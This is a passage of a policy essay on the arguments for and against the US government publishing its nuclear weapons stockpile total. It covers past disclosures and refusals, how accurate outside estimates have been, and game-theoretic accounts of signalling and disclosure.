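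The refusal of 2019 is the best evidence for this argument. Within days, *The Pentagon Refuses to Disclose the Size of the Nuclear Arsenal*, from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, suggested that the administration might be hiding a plan to build more tactical weapons. It cited a projection that the government would spend $15 billion on such weapons and their delivery systems over ten years. In fact, the total the Pentagon withheld was 37 warheads lower than the last one it had published. If an American group that favored disclosure could suspect a build-up because of the refusal, so could a Russian or Chinese planner whose job is to assume the worst.

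### The charge of hypocrisy

American officials regularly criticize Russia and China for hiding the size of their arsenals. After Washington refused to disclose its own total in 2023 and again in February 2024, the Federation of American Scientists (2024) argued in a March 25 letter to President Biden that a responsible nuclear state should provide the transparency it urges on others. The Federation said that secrecy let Russia and China "pass off U.S. criticism as hypocrisy" and made American diplomats less effective at promoting openness elsewhere.

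The American Security Project had made a similar complaint in 2019, writing that the Pentagon was "implicitly condoning" other countries' secrecy while Washington was pressing North Korea to disclose its entire arsenal. Kristensen added in an article for the Federation of American Scientists that the refusal meant Britain and France would have to reconsider their own openness or be out of step with their largest ally.

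The United States probably gains little with China itself by avoiding the charge. When the Biden administration published the total in 2021, the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times dismissed it. *Despite disclosure, US still not transparent in nuclear arsenals* presented the release as a move to draw China into arms control talks, and objected that Washington could "disclose" any number it liked because nobody could check. Publication may do more to persuade governments that have not taken a side. In *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, Kristensen predicted in 2010 that states which kept their totals secret would now look like obstacles to disarmament. Their reputations could suffer in this way even if Beijing never published anything.

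### Deterrence, voters and the default of openness

Both sides appeal to deterrence. To deter an attack, a state must convince its adversary that it can hit back, so it cannot hide everything. Aftergood (2019) relied on this point in an October petition to the Energy Department, writing that a credible official total "enhances deterrence" and builds confidence. Aftergood judged any harm from release to be insignificant, and thought release worthwhile "even if other nations do not immediately follow our lead".

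The domestic argument for publishing does not depend on foreign governments. In its letter to Biden, the Federation of American Scientists wrote that citizens need the figures to monitor their government and cast informed votes. Outside estimates might serve the same purpose, and the Federation had conceded in 2021 that its own were "probably quite accurate," but it still wanted an official figure so that officials could discuss the subject freely in public. Because the number was secret in 2013, Donald Cook could give only rounded percentages, from which Kristensen inferred a cut that had not happened.

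One argument for publication holds even if publishing brings no benefit. The Defense official said in 2010 that "we should only classify where necessary", which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants secrecy. In a 2024 letter, the Federation went further and questioned whether the government had any legal basis for withholding a new total after releasing so many old ones. That goes too far, because the Atomic Energy Act lets the two departments judge the risk of each release, and the risk could change as Russia fights a war or China builds more missiles. The Federation had a stronger case in July 2024, when it said it had been vindicated by the release of totals that the government had earlier refused to disclose. The release shows that by then officials saw no unacceptable risk in publishing those totals, or the one for September 2023, which was less than a year old.

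### Reasons to keep it secret

The refusal letters do not make a case for secrecy, and those of 2019 and 2020 gave no reason. The agencies came closest to giving one in 2023, when they wrote that they did not believe release was "in the best interest of the United States". The Federation quoted those words to Biden and called them "incorrect, insufficient". They state a conclusion, and they do not match the test in the Act, which is whether publication would pose an unreasonable risk to defense and security. A release could easily fail to serve the country's best interest without posing that risk.

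The Defense Department has sometimes resisted releasing the stockpile total since 1992, but it has not published an argument that outsiders could assess. Intelligence officials raised the only objection that became known in detail in 2010, which concerned what would-be bomb-makers might work out about plutonium.

The Washington Times (2010) defended secrecy more fully in an editorial two days after the first release. The editors wrote that a "healthy dread" of American weapons had kept the country safe, and that precise information about them could only help adversaries plan against the United States. They did not expect other nuclear powers to become more open in return. They were wrong that the United States had never released such information before, since the totals through 1961 were already public. They also did not explain how the exact figure of 5,113 would help an adversary more than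 an estimate of about 5,000.

*Truth or Dare* (Oliker, Stärk and colleagues, 2023) sets out the logic of both openness and ambiguity. If secrecy leads rivals to overestimate a country's strength and resolve, they will take fewer risks. If they think the secrecy hides weakness, they may take more. A government that chooses ambiguity is therefore betting that its rivals will overestimate it. Britain has given the clearest official defense of that choice. In 2021 it adopted a "policy of deliberate ambiguity" about some of its figures, meant to complicate potential aggressors' calculations and to discourage anyone from seeking a first-strike advantage.

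According to the first-strike argument, an adversary that has located some warheads but does not know the total has to worry about the ones it has missed. If the other side then declares a total that matches the number found, the adversary may conclude that it can destroy them all. Fetter described this danger, but thought that revealing warhead locations would not endanger the United States, Russia, Britain or France, because each keeps submarines at sea that an attacker cannot find and destroy. The same reasoning applies to declaring only the total, which reveals much less. Fetter thought that secrecy suited states with much smaller forces than their adversaries, and gave China and Israel as examples at the time.

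Anyone making the argument for the United States has to explain why a country with thousands of warheads should behave like one with a few hundred. The usual answer is that the United States may soon face two rivals of its own size. In February 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned of "not one, but two, nuclear peers in Russia and China". Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official now at the National Institute for Public Policy, quoted Rubio with approval in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (2026) and argued against accepting limits that Russia might evade and China had never accepted. He cited a Defense Department projection that China would have 1,500 warheads by 2035, and a remark by President Trump that China would catch up within five years. Schneider wants the United States to load more of its stored warheads onto missiles, which could raise the number on its long-range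 missiles from about 1,360 to about 2,626.

Schneider does not discuss publishing the stockpile total, so what follows is an inference. A country that plans to draw on its reserve might not want rivals to know how large the reserve is. Russia and China could use an up-to-date total to work out the most warheads the United States could load without building new ones or returning retired ones to service. But this could also be a reason to publish, because a large reserve deters only those who know about it. Schneider includes several estimates of how many warheads each side could load, and does not treat them as dangerous to print.

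A government can publish how many warheads it has and still leave adversaries unsure when it would use them. The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review kept "some ambiguity" about the circumstances in which the United States would use nuclear weapons, and in March of that year the administration declassified the stockpile total of 3,822 warheads.

### The total as a political ceiling

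Another possible reason for secrecy is that a published number is hard to exceed. Clinton presented the total as a record of American commitments, and every later reduction strengthened that claim. An increase would look like a broken promise, even if it came from routine maintenance. A president who thought the country needed more warheads would have to defend the increase publicly every year to Congress, allies and the parties to the NPT.

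A published total can help people judge proposals for a larger force. Schneider endorsed a Heritage Foundation analyst's recommendation of 4,625 deployed weapons by 2050, and thought the United States needed something closer to that number now. The official total for September 2023 was 3,748, including warheads in storage, so the proposal calls for at least 877 more warheads than the entire stockpile contained. Without the official total, the proposal's supporters and opponents would be arguing over estimates.

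No official seems to have publicly defended secrecy as a way to avoid embarrassment, and one could hardly do so, since federal regulations forbid keeping information classified for that reason. Oliker and colleagues come closest to attributing this motive to a government, suggesting that the Biden administration withheld the figure in 2022 mainly because other states had not followed its example, and "perhaps also because the numbers have not shrunk". The second reason looks wrong, because the withheld total turned out to be 37 warheads lower than the previous one. Britain is a better example. In a 2021 policy review, it raised its published cap on warheads and stopped publishing some of its other figures.

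Supporters of publication would agree that an official total constrains a build-up, but they see this as one of its benefits. Even if the two sides agree on all the relevant facts, they disagree about whether it should be easy for the United States to add warheads.

### Reasons to trade it

Someone who thinks the total is valuable but need not stay secret forever may want to trade it for something. Congress wrote this idea into law in 1992, with the clause (repealed two years later) that let the President publish stockpile data under a reciprocal agreement with former Soviet republics. The same year, the Senate adopted an amendment named for Senator Joe Biden while considering the START I treaty. It called for cooperative arrangements to monitor the number of stockpiled weapons on each side.

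The Clinton administration then tried to make the trade. Fetter recounts that it first rejected a German proposal for a register of all countries' nuclear weapons, but in September 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to exchange detailed information on their total stockpiles. The United States gave Russia a draft agreement in June 1995. Each side would tell the other its current totals of warheads and bomb material, how many warheads it had dismantled each year since 1980, and how much bomb material it had produced each year since 1970. Russia declined to discuss the draft. The American who chaired the joint working group recalled that some of the Russians "gave the impression" that the request went well beyond anything they would consider. In 1997 the two presidents agreed to include warhead transparency in a START III treaty, but that treaty stalled, mainly over missile defense,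 and the treaty their successors signed in 2002 did not cover warhead transparency.

That attempt failed when relations between Washington and Moscow were far better than they are now. A trade also need not inform the public. The 1995 draft provided for a confidential exchange, so American voters would have learned nothing from it.

The Strategic Posture Commission, whose 12 members Congress had appointed from both parties, came close to this position in 2009. In the nonproliferation chapter of *America's Strategic Posture* (Perry, Schlesinger and colleagues, 2009), it urged the United States to lead a global transparency initiative by example, and also to pursue "reciprocal" transparency on warheads and bomb material. It suggested starting with an agreement under which the United States and Russia would report regularly on their inventories and nuclear spending, and which the other nuclear-weapon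 states could later join.

The commission advised Washington both to lead by example, which meant acting first, and to seek an agreement, which meant waiting for Russia. It did not say what Washington should do if Russia refused, as Russia had in 1995. In 2010 the Obama administration followed the first part of this advice and released the total without an agreement. The commission's caution about unilateral steps applied mostly to cutting weapons. Perry and colleagues opposed substantial unilateral reductions in deployed strategic warheads, but they wanted the government to resume reporting yearly dismantlements without conditions, because the figures would help American diplomats show progress under Article VI.

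A lack of reciprocity may explain the later refusals better than any theory of deterrence. The unnamed official who spoke to Aftergood in 2019 complained that disclosure had not made Russia more open, and Oliker and colleagues give much the same explanation for 2022. If that was the reason, the government bargained badly, because it did not say in its refusals what Russia or China would have to publish to get the next American figure.

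Patty-Jane Geller, then an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation think tank, stated the underlying grievance most plainly in *Why Did US Declassify Size of Its Nuclear Stockpile?* (2021). She pointed out that Russia publishes nothing about its shorter-range warheads, which outside analysts put at about 2,000, and that China was building as many as 360 new missile silos while refusing to share any information. She thought an American gesture was unlikely to change either country's plans, especially as both knew that the US arsenal could only shrink until the country rebuilt its weapons factories. That last claim was too strong, because the figures released the same week showed that the stockpile had grown by 20 warheads in fiscal year 2019.

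Geller also conceded that publishing the total "probably doesn't do much harm". This undermines the case for secrecy, because if release is harmless but useless, there is no reason under the Act to classify the number. It also weakens the case for a trade, since Russia and China will not offer much for information that does so little for them.

The American total has little bargaining value. The government has already published the figures for every year through 2023. From 2017 to 2023 the total never changed by more than 55 warheads in a year, so unless a build-up has begun, Moscow would learn very little from a new figure. Russia has never published its total and would be giving up far more. A negotiator could offer a commitment to regular reporting instead of a single number. That offer is more valuable now that New START no longer requires the two countries to give each other data on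 their deployed warheads.

At the 2000 NPT review conference, according to Oliker and colleagues, China wanted to confine disclosures to negotiated arms limitation agreements and link them to promises by the other nuclear-weapon states not to use nuclear weapons first. The United States has rejected such a promise, so trading one total for another would not meet China's terms.

Fetter described a technique that might help settle who goes first. Two countries could exchange encrypted lists of all their warheads, then hand over a key that unlocked only the totals, and later keys for the breakdown by type and site. Because each side would have handed over its full list at the start, it could not easily change its numbers afterward. But a country would still have to want the exchange, and Russia did not want a simpler one in 1995.

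Supporters of publication reply that the government should not make its own citizens and allies wait for Moscow and Beijing to be open too. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in 2023 that transparency is a norm that serves international and democratic purposes whatever rivals do, and is "not a gift to adversaries". After Russia suspended New START, more than two dozen organizations, former officials and experts made a similar appeal to Biden. They called the suspension "deeply troubling" and urged the United States to keep setting an example, according to Global Zero's *Arms Control Experts Urge Biden Not to Follow Putin's Lead on Nukes*.

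This is a good reply to someone like Geller, who thinks that release does little harm. It will not persuade anyone who believes that the total helps an enemy, because that harm might outweigh a benefit to voters. The case for secrecy therefore depends on whether the official total tells an adversary anything useful that it could not already estimate. The hope of calming rivals depends on whether they will give weight to a number they cannot check. Both the officials who wanted to set an example in 2010 and those who later complained that nobody had followed it were making claims about how the other nuclear-armed states would respond, or had responded, to the publication of the American total.

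## How much the total tells an adversary

Only one specific danger from publishing the total became public in 2010. Intelligence officials worried that a country trying to build its first bomb could divide the amount of plutonium the United States held for weapons by the number of American warheads. From the average amount per warhead, it might learn something about how much a weapon needs. In Arms Control Wonk, Jeffrey Lewis attributed this objection to Dennis Blair.

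### The plutonium objection

The United States had declared its military plutonium total in the mid-1990s, so anyone who learned the number of warheads could work out the average amount of plutonium in each, which was still classified. Publishing the stockpile total would therefore have revealed that average too, and an official whose job was to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had some reason to object.

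This average was officially secret, but Lewis pointed out that anyone could already estimate it from the plutonium declaration and what was known in the 1990s about plans for the stockpile. Officials had also done similar calculations in public. In 2007 the Energy Department announced a plutonium surplus and said how many weapons it could make. The State Department made the same kind of conversion in a fact sheet on a disposal agreement with Russia, published on the day of Lewis's post. After the government released the stockpile total, administration officials noted that several websites already gave the average, according to The Week's *Counting up the nukes*.

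Secretary of State Hillary Clinton gave the simpler answer that reliable private estimates of the stockpile were readily available, according to a Washington Post report that SASSI, an Islamabad think tank, reposted as *Obama administration discloses size of U.S. nuclear arsenal* (2010). This meets the objection, because an adversary who divides the total to find an average can use a private estimate nearly as well as the official number. The latest private estimate in May 2010 was 5,100 warheads, and replacing it with the official 5,113 changes the average by about a quarter of one percent.

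The release could add official confirmation. Lawrence Journal-World's *Private sleuths pierced nuclear veil*, a news report from that week, described the amount of plutonium in a bomb as widely known but not officially confirmed. Confirmation is useful to a government that distrusts what it reads on websites. But an average over thousands of warheads of different types does not give the amount in any particular one or explain how to build one. According to the Department of Defense briefing, the intelligence agencies' final assessment gave officials very high confidence that release posed no proliferation risk.

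The plutonium objection does not work against later releases, even for someone who rejects that assessment. The 2010 fact sheet gave the total for every year back to 1962, including the years in the 1990s when the United States declared its plutonium. Anyone has been able to do the division since May 3, 2010, so the total for September 2024 would add nothing to it, and withholding later totals could not undo any harm of this kind from the first release.

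Nobody is known to have used the plutonium argument to explain a later refusal. The Washington Times (2021) reported that the Trump administration had withheld the number to protect its efforts to deter nuclear-armed adversaries. That is a different concern, about Russia and China, which have had nuclear weapons for decades and do not need American figures to build them. Whether it is justified depends on how much the official total would add to what those countries could already find out.

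### Outside estimates and the official figures

Russia and China do not publish their estimates of the American stockpile, but they can read the ones FAS publishes. Before each US disclosure, an adversary therefore knew at least as much as FAS had published.

Accounts of the 2010 release give two figures for the FAS estimate because the researchers lowered it after February 2009. Kristensen wrote at the time that the official total, 5,113 warheads as of September 2009, was 87 off the estimate "we made in February 2009", so that estimate was 5,200. The Lawrence Journal-World report gives the most recent estimate as 5,100, which is 13 short. The February 2009 estimate may have been closer to the true number than the 87-warhead difference suggests, because the official total for September 2008 was 5,273 and the number in February 2009 probably lay between the two totals.

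In 1984 Thomas Cochran and William Arkin published the first volume of a databook on nuclear weapons, compiled from records requests, congressional hearings and budget documents. Energy Department officials called them in to ask where the numbers came from. "They thought there was a leak in the system," Cochran recalled. They first estimated the 1984 stockpile at 26,000 warheads, about 2,500 too high, and later refined the estimate to 23,717. The official total, published in 2010, was 23,459.

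Despite these successes, the official total for 2007 corrected a large error in public estimates. In September of that year, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Today and Tomorrow* (Kristensen 2007) put the stockpile at 9,900 warheads. The official total for the end of that month was 5,709, so the best public estimate was 73 percent too high. It was also at least three years out of date, because the stockpile had last been as large as 9,900 at some point between September 2003 and September 2004.

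The researchers corrected the mistake that December, using a White House announcement that the stockpile would be "nearly 50 percent" below its 2001 level by the end of the year. Other officials added that a further cut of 15 percent would follow by 2012. The government would not say how many warheads this meant, but the researchers had a good figure for 2001, about 10,500 (the official one is 10,526). Kristensen's *White House Announces (Secret) Nuclear Weapons Cuts* used it to calculate a stockpile of about 5,400. The official total for the following September was 5,273. The near-perfect estimate of 2010 therefore relied a good deal on a percentage the government had published while keeping the total secret.

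The table compares FAS estimates with the official counts. The estimates usually date from some months after the count. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, helped produce the early ones.

| Official count as of | Official stockpile | FAS stockpile estimate off by | Official number retired | FAS estimate of retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | 5,709 | 4,191 | None given | None compared |
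| September 2009 | 5,113 | 13 | "Several thousand" | 3,500–4,500 |
| September 2013 | 4,804 | 154 | "Several thousand" | About 2,500 |
| September 2014 | 4,717 | 43 | About 2,500 | 2,340 |
| September 2015 | 4,571 | About 100 | None given | About 2,300 |
| September 2017 | 3,822 | 178 | None given | None compared |
| September 2020 | 3,750 | 50 | About 2,000 | 1,750 |
| September 2023 | 3,748 | 40 | About 2,000 | 1,336 |

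Every stockpile estimate in the table except the one for 2007 was within 5 percent of the official count. The table has no entry for September 2016. The government had retired 553 warheads in the year before that count, so anyone who assumed that the stockpile was still at its 2015 level would have been about 14 percent too high. The larger errors mostly came when the government acted in a way that outsiders didn't expect. For instance, the estimate for 2015 was about 100 warheads too high. In *US Nuclear Stockpile Numbers Published Enroute To Hiroshima*, Kristensen attributed this to the government retiring warheads faster than in the previous three years. He thought the Navy had probably finished with some of its missile warheads early.

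An adversary therefore learns most from an official total when the stockpile has changed a lot since the last one. Anyone who relied on public estimates would have learned a lot from a total published in September 2007. The total for September 2023 moved the public estimate by about 1 percent. Regular publication keeps each new figure close to the old one, so each release reveals less than one that follows a long silence. An official who worries about what a new total would disclose in 2026 has more reason to worry about one released after ten years of secrecy.

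Foreign intelligence services may have known about the cuts before 2007 from their own sources. Russia also had data exchanges and inspections under the strategic arms treaties. According to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, the two countries carried out 328 on-site inspections under New START and exchanged 25,017 notifications before Russia suspended the treaty. These covered only missiles, bombers and the warheads on them, not the whole stockpile, but they helped each side check its estimates. Russia can no longer check its estimates this way, so an official total would be somewhat more useful to it now than in 2010.

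The biggest surprise in the 2024 release was the number of retired warheads. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) had estimated 1,336, a third below the government's figure of about 2,000. FAS attributed the error to the "surprisingly low number of warheads dismantled in recent years". By its own account, it had made the same kind of mistake in 2021, when it assumed that workers were still dismantling about 300 warheads a year, although the rate had dropped to 184.

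Retired warheads matter least to an enemy's war plans because they take so much work to return to the stockpile. They still have some value, since some new American weapons reuse parts from old ones. But the Energy official said at the 2010 briefing that, "on the surface," publishing their number should not harm national security. The government still took almost five years to publish it.

### What a yearly series adds

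A single total gives the size of the stockpile on one day. The government has also published a total for the end of every fiscal year from 1962 to 2023, and the number of warheads dismantled in each fiscal year from 1994 to 2023. With these a reader can work out how the queue of retired warheads changed, even in years when the government did not give its size:

change in the queue = fall in the stockpile − warheads dismantled

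According to *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, the stockpile fell from 5,273 warheads to 5,113 in fiscal year 2009 (October 2008 to September 2009), so 160 warheads moved from it to the queue for dismantlement. Workers dismantled 356 warheads that year, so the queue shrank by 196 if no other warheads entered or left it.

The rule assumes that every warhead that left the stockpile joined the queue, that every dismantled warhead came from the queue, and that the government added no newly built warheads. Returning a retired warhead to the stockpile causes no error, because the stockpile grows by one and the queue shrinks by one. But a newly built warhead adds one to the stockpile without shortening the queue, so the rule undercounts the queue by one.

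The government has since published enough figures to test the rule. It put the queue of retired warheads at about 2,500 in September 2014. Over the next two years the stockpile fell by 699 warheads and workers dismantled 367, so the rule predicts a queue of about 2,830 by September 2016. Kristensen reports in *Obama Administration Announces Unilateral Nuclear Weapon Cuts* that Vice President Biden put the number at about 2,800 in January 2017. The rule also fits the official figure for September 2020.

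The rule fails only for the latest figure, where it gives about 1,630 warheads instead of 2,000. Slow dismantlement can therefore explain only about 300 of the 664 warheads by which FAS's estimate was off. There is no agreed explanation for the rest. The U.S. government wrote in July 2024 that about 2,000 warheads "are currently retired", without giving a date, so the figure may include warheads retired after September 2023. Or the government may not have updated the sentence, which also appears word for word in its October 2021 fact sheet.

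Specialists still disagree about the number of retired warheads. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Arsenal and Missile Types* lists about 2,000. The FAS researchers gave 1,342 in February 2026, close to their estimate before the official figure came out. Their number would fit the rule if workers had dismantled roughly 120 to 140 warheads a year since September 2023 and few others had been retired.

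The rule also works backward, which shows that the government revealed more than it intended. At the 2010 briefing, the Energy official disputed independent estimates of 8,000 to 9,000 warheads in all but could not give the exact number because it was still classified. Once Secretary of State John Kerry had disclosed the figure for 2014, anyone could calculate the one for 2009. Between those dates the stockpile fell by 396 and workers dismantled 1,503 warheads, so the queue in September 2009 must have held about 3,600. Adding the stockpile gives about 8,700 warheads, which is inside the range the official had disputed. Kristensen's estimate in May 2010, close to 9,600, was too high.

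In this way a later release can expose an earlier secret. Officials deciding whether to publish a number have to consider what it reveals together with everything already published, including figures for other years. In this case the secret was harmless, because by 2015 the size of the 2009 queue interested mainly historians.

The series also shows the current pace of dismantlement at the Pantex plant. When the figures for fiscal year 2015 showed only 109 warheads dismantled, the NNSA attributed this to safety reviews, unusually frequent lightning and a strike at the plant. Pantex also rebuilds the warheads that the United States is keeping, so a foreign analyst might try to judge from these figures how quickly the country could expand its arsenal.

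The figures are a poor guide to how well the plant is working. Different warhead types take different amounts of work, and the Energy official said in 2010 that some of the oldest and largest need special procedures, which the laboratories check several times. A low number may mean that the plant is having problems, is working on difficult warheads, or has moved staff to other jobs. The *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* survey quotes the Energy Department's list of causes, which includes staffing, equipment, logistics and policy. An analyst studying the plant would learn more from the department's published plans and budget requests.

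Even an unusual change in the total can reveal little. When the stockpile grew by 20 warheads in fiscal year 2019, FAS could not tell whether the extra warheads were newly built W76-2s (low-yield warheads for submarine missiles) or retired warheads returned to the stockpile, and the yearly figures don't show which. The US dismantled 284 warheads that year, so the queue of retired warheads awaiting dismantlement shrank by 304 if the extra 20 came from it and by 284 if they did not. An official figure for the queue, rounded to the nearest hundred or thousand, could hide that difference.

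The increase did not reveal how many W76-2s there were either, because the yearly figures show only the net of warheads added and removed. W76-2 production continued until June 2020, but by that September the stockpile had fallen by 55.

### What the total hides

The total doesn't show how many warheads there are of each type, or how many are active, in Europe, or ready to fire. Officials declined to give any of these numbers in 2010. When a reporter asked whether the total included "backpack nukes", the Defense official said only that it covered every weapon in the stockpile.

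A total doesn't show how it divides up, but an adversary could combine it with other published numbers. According to Collina, the State Department announced in April 2010 that the US had 1,968 operationally deployed strategic warheads at the end of 2009. Subtracting these from the stockpile total of 5,113 leaves 3,145, ignoring the three months between the two counts. That remainder includes shorter-range weapons, spares, and warheads held in reserve, so an adversary could use the two official figures to put a fairly firm upper limit on the reserve.

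To go further, an adversary would need estimates. *U.S. nuclear forces, 2010* (Norris and Kristensen, 2010) divided the remainder into about 500 shorter-range warheads and about 2,600 in reserve. The official total confirmed that the sum of the paper's estimates was roughly right, but not that the division was. If the paper had counted 100 shorter-range warheads too many and 100 reserve warheads too few, the sum would have been the same.

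An official total can show that an estimate is wrong without showing which part is wrong. In 2018 the official total was 178 warheads below the FAS estimate. The Los Alamos Study Group (2018), which follows the weapons laboratories, subtracted all 178 from its figure for the reserve and left its figure for deployed warheads unchanged. This was a sensible guess, because outsiders knew far more about deployed warheads, but other corrections would also have fit the total.

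Since 2023 the total has become harder to break down. In its last published figure under New START, the United States counted 1,419 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers as of March 1, 2023. Subtracting that from the stockpile of 3,748 that September leaves 2,329, which is only a rough guide to the number in storage because the treaty counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, whatever it could carry. The government has published no such figure since, so an adversary would have no current count to subtract from a total for September 2026. That total would give an adversary a firmer idea of the arsenal's size but less of an idea of its makeup than the 2010 total did.

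The number of American bombs in Europe is better protected. FAS researchers estimated about 200 in 2010 and about 100 in 2026. If the United States ships a bomb home and keeps it in the stockpile, the total does not change. The official fact sheets say that the number of shorter-range weapons of all kinds has fallen by more than 90 percent since 1991, but they do not give the 1991 number. An outsider would have to estimate it, and a small error would matter, because each percentage point of a large starting number equals many of the weapons that remain. The White House took a bigger risk with its percentages in 2007, when outsiders had an accurate starting figure.

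A large change in the total can help an adversary narrow down which types of warhead were involved. When the stockpile fell by 553 warheads in fiscal year 2016, the government did not say which types it had retired. Kristensen thought they were probably surplus submarine warheads and bombs, perhaps with some W84s, a warhead made for a cruise missile that the United States gave up in the 1980s. The W84s could not account for the whole cut, because the United States had built fewer than 400 of them. Only the Energy Department's later plan for the stockpile settled what had become of them, reporting that Pantex had finished dismantling all the W84s remaining in the queue.

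Similarly, in 2018 Kristensen guessed in *Despite Rhetoric, US Stockpile Continues to Decline* that most of the warheads retired the year before were old submarine warheads that the Navy no longer needed for rebuilding. The total gave him the size of the cut, and the government's published rebuilding plans suggested which warheads it included. Officials who want to keep the number of each type secret would do better to examine what they say about individual weapons programs.

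The total shows almost nothing about how many weapons the United States could fire at short notice, which is the most valuable of these secrets to an enemy planning an attack. Kristensen has listed nine official categories of readiness, four based on what a warhead is for and five on where it is kept and how much upkeep it gets, and the total combines all nine. At the 2010 briefing, a reporter tried to use the range that an earlier treaty allowed to work out how many weapons a president could launch. The Defense official replied that "the math isn't that direct", because submarines and land-based missiles have different alert rates and bombers do not normally have weapons aboard.

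The total would also not show whether a country had moved warheads from storage onto its missiles and bombers, the change that the end of New START has made easiest. The FAS researchers think that the United States and Russia could each load several hundred stored warheads this way. The stockpile includes both stored and loaded warheads, so the United States could greatly increase the number it has ready to use while publishing the same total as the year before.

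A lasting expansion would show up in the total, because newly built warheads and retired ones returned to service both raise it. A government planning an expansion has more to hide than the governments that refused to publish between 2019 and early 2024, whose withheld totals were all between 3,713 and 3,805 warheads. But the yearly figure would rarely be the first sign, because Congress has to pay for new warheads and the Energy Department describes its production plans in public documents years before the warheads enter the stockpile.

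## What a voluntary and unverified number can signal

No treaty has ever let foreign inspectors count the whole American stockpile. The Energy and Defense Departments supply the total and decide whether to publish it. When the Biden administration released a new figure in 2021, the Chinese newspaper Global Times complained that Washington could announce any number it liked. The complaint is fair, but the number still has some value. Economists have studied similar problems since the 1970s, often using the example of a seller who knows more about the goods than the buyer, and political scientists have applied their results to states. This research covers when to believe a claim that nobody can check and what to conclude when a state makes no claim.

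### Cheap talk

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing to make it, nobody can check it, and nobody punishes the speaker for lying. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still carry rough information. In the paper's model, a sender who knows some quantity sends a message to a receiver, whose response affects them both. When each side allows for the other's motives, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the true value.

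Suppose a country has between 1,000 and 5,000 warheads, every number is equally likely, and it wants its rivals to think it has 500 more than it does. If the rivals believed exact figures, the country would always add 500, so they can't take an exact figure at face value. But they can believe the country if it says only whether its arsenal is above or below 2,000. They will guess the middle of the range, which is 1,500 if they hear "below" and 3,500 if they hear "above". A country with exactly 2,000 warheads would like them to guess 2,500. Both guesses miss that by 1,000, so it has no reason to prefer either statement. If it has fewer warheads, it does better by saying "below", and if it has more, it does better by saying "above", so it tells the truth in both cases.

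If the country wants to exaggerate by *b* warheads, the dividing line is at 3,000 − 2*b*. At *b* = 1,000, the line reaches the bottom of the range, and the country can say nothing that its rivals would believe. A country that wants to add only 100 can truthfully place itself in one of four ranges, with dividing lines at 1,400, 2,200 and 3,400. Trager (2024) notes the general result in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* that communication can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer.

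By this reasoning, the American total should mean more to Japan or Germany than to Russia or China. An ally that depends on American protection wants much the same things as Washington and has little reason to suspect a trick. A rival has to ask what Washington wants it to think. Without other evidence, it would treat 3,748 as a vague claim to have a few thousand warheads, which is still some information. The economists Farrell and Rabin suspected that most information sharing does not depend on costly signals.

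### Signals that cost something

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) treated higher education as a way for talented workers to show employers their talent, which employers cannot see directly. If talented people find a degree easier to earn, less talented people may decide that it is not worth the trouble, so employers can learn something from who has one. A costly signal is an act that persuades because someone with other abilities or intentions would have to give up too much to do it.

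*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways leaders can send such signals to other states. They can sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by making a commitment that people at home will punish them for breaking. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two more kinds of cost. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever the other side does, like the upkeep of a nuclear base in an allied country. Reducible costs come at the start, but the state can offset them later if it does what it said it would.

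Publishing the stockpile total costs almost no money. The government permanently gives up a secret, but the secret has little value because outside estimates are usually within 5 percent of the total. This makes publication safe but also less persuasive as a signal, because a hostile government could also publish a total that gives its rivals almost no new information.

Quek's experiments suggest that small costs may not make a signal more credible. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs raised credibility when they were high, but signals with low costs of these kinds did no better than signals with none. Only reducible costs helped even when they were low, and publishing a total seems unlikely to involve any. However, the mechanisms Quek tested are mainly ways to show resolve, while a state that publishes its stockpile is usually trying to show restraint.

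Costly signals can also reassure, and Quek cites Andrew Kydd and others on this use. A state can reasonably trust a rival that takes a risk to cooperate if a rival with hostile plans would not have taken it. Publishing the total does not meet this condition, because a government planning a build-up could publish this year's total as safely as a peaceful one. Its new warheads might not enter the count for years. Retiring warheads is a better signal, and other countries can learn of it from the published series. But the reason for retiring them matters too. In 2021 the Federation of American Scientists wrote that it expected further reductions because the military no longer needed the warheads, not because the US wanted to be nice to Moscow and Beijing.

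The published series might still constrain the government by making broken promises visible. In 2016 the NNSA said it would speed up dismantlement by 20 percent starting in fiscal year 2018. It planned to finish dismantling all the warheads retired before 2009 by the end of fiscal year 2021, a year ahead of schedule. Workers dismantled 354 warheads in fiscal year 2017, but only 243, 284 and 184 in the next three years. FAS noted in 2021 that the pledge seemed to have faded from recent official documents.

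Nobody in the government seems to have faced serious consequences for this. The Trump administration had withheld the dismantlement figures along with the stockpile totals, so outsiders could not see the slowdown until October 2021. A commitment does little to constrain a government that can stop publishing the evidence.

A reliable promise to publish every year would be a stronger signal, because the government would be agreeing in advance to release embarrassing figures as well as flattering ones. Quek would call this an installment cost, and notes that a state may need a further commitment to convince others that it will keep bearing such a cost. A law requiring annual publication could provide that commitment. The departments declined to make even an administrative commitment in December 2014, when FAS asked them to declassify all future totals at once.

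### Five countries and what their silence reveals

A different theory applies when a state can withhold information but cannot lie. An audience can then learn the truth even from states that would prefer to hide it.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that can hold 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may put any true statement on the label, or none. A buyer who sees no label should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should read "at least six" as exactly six, so the seller gains nothing by being vague.

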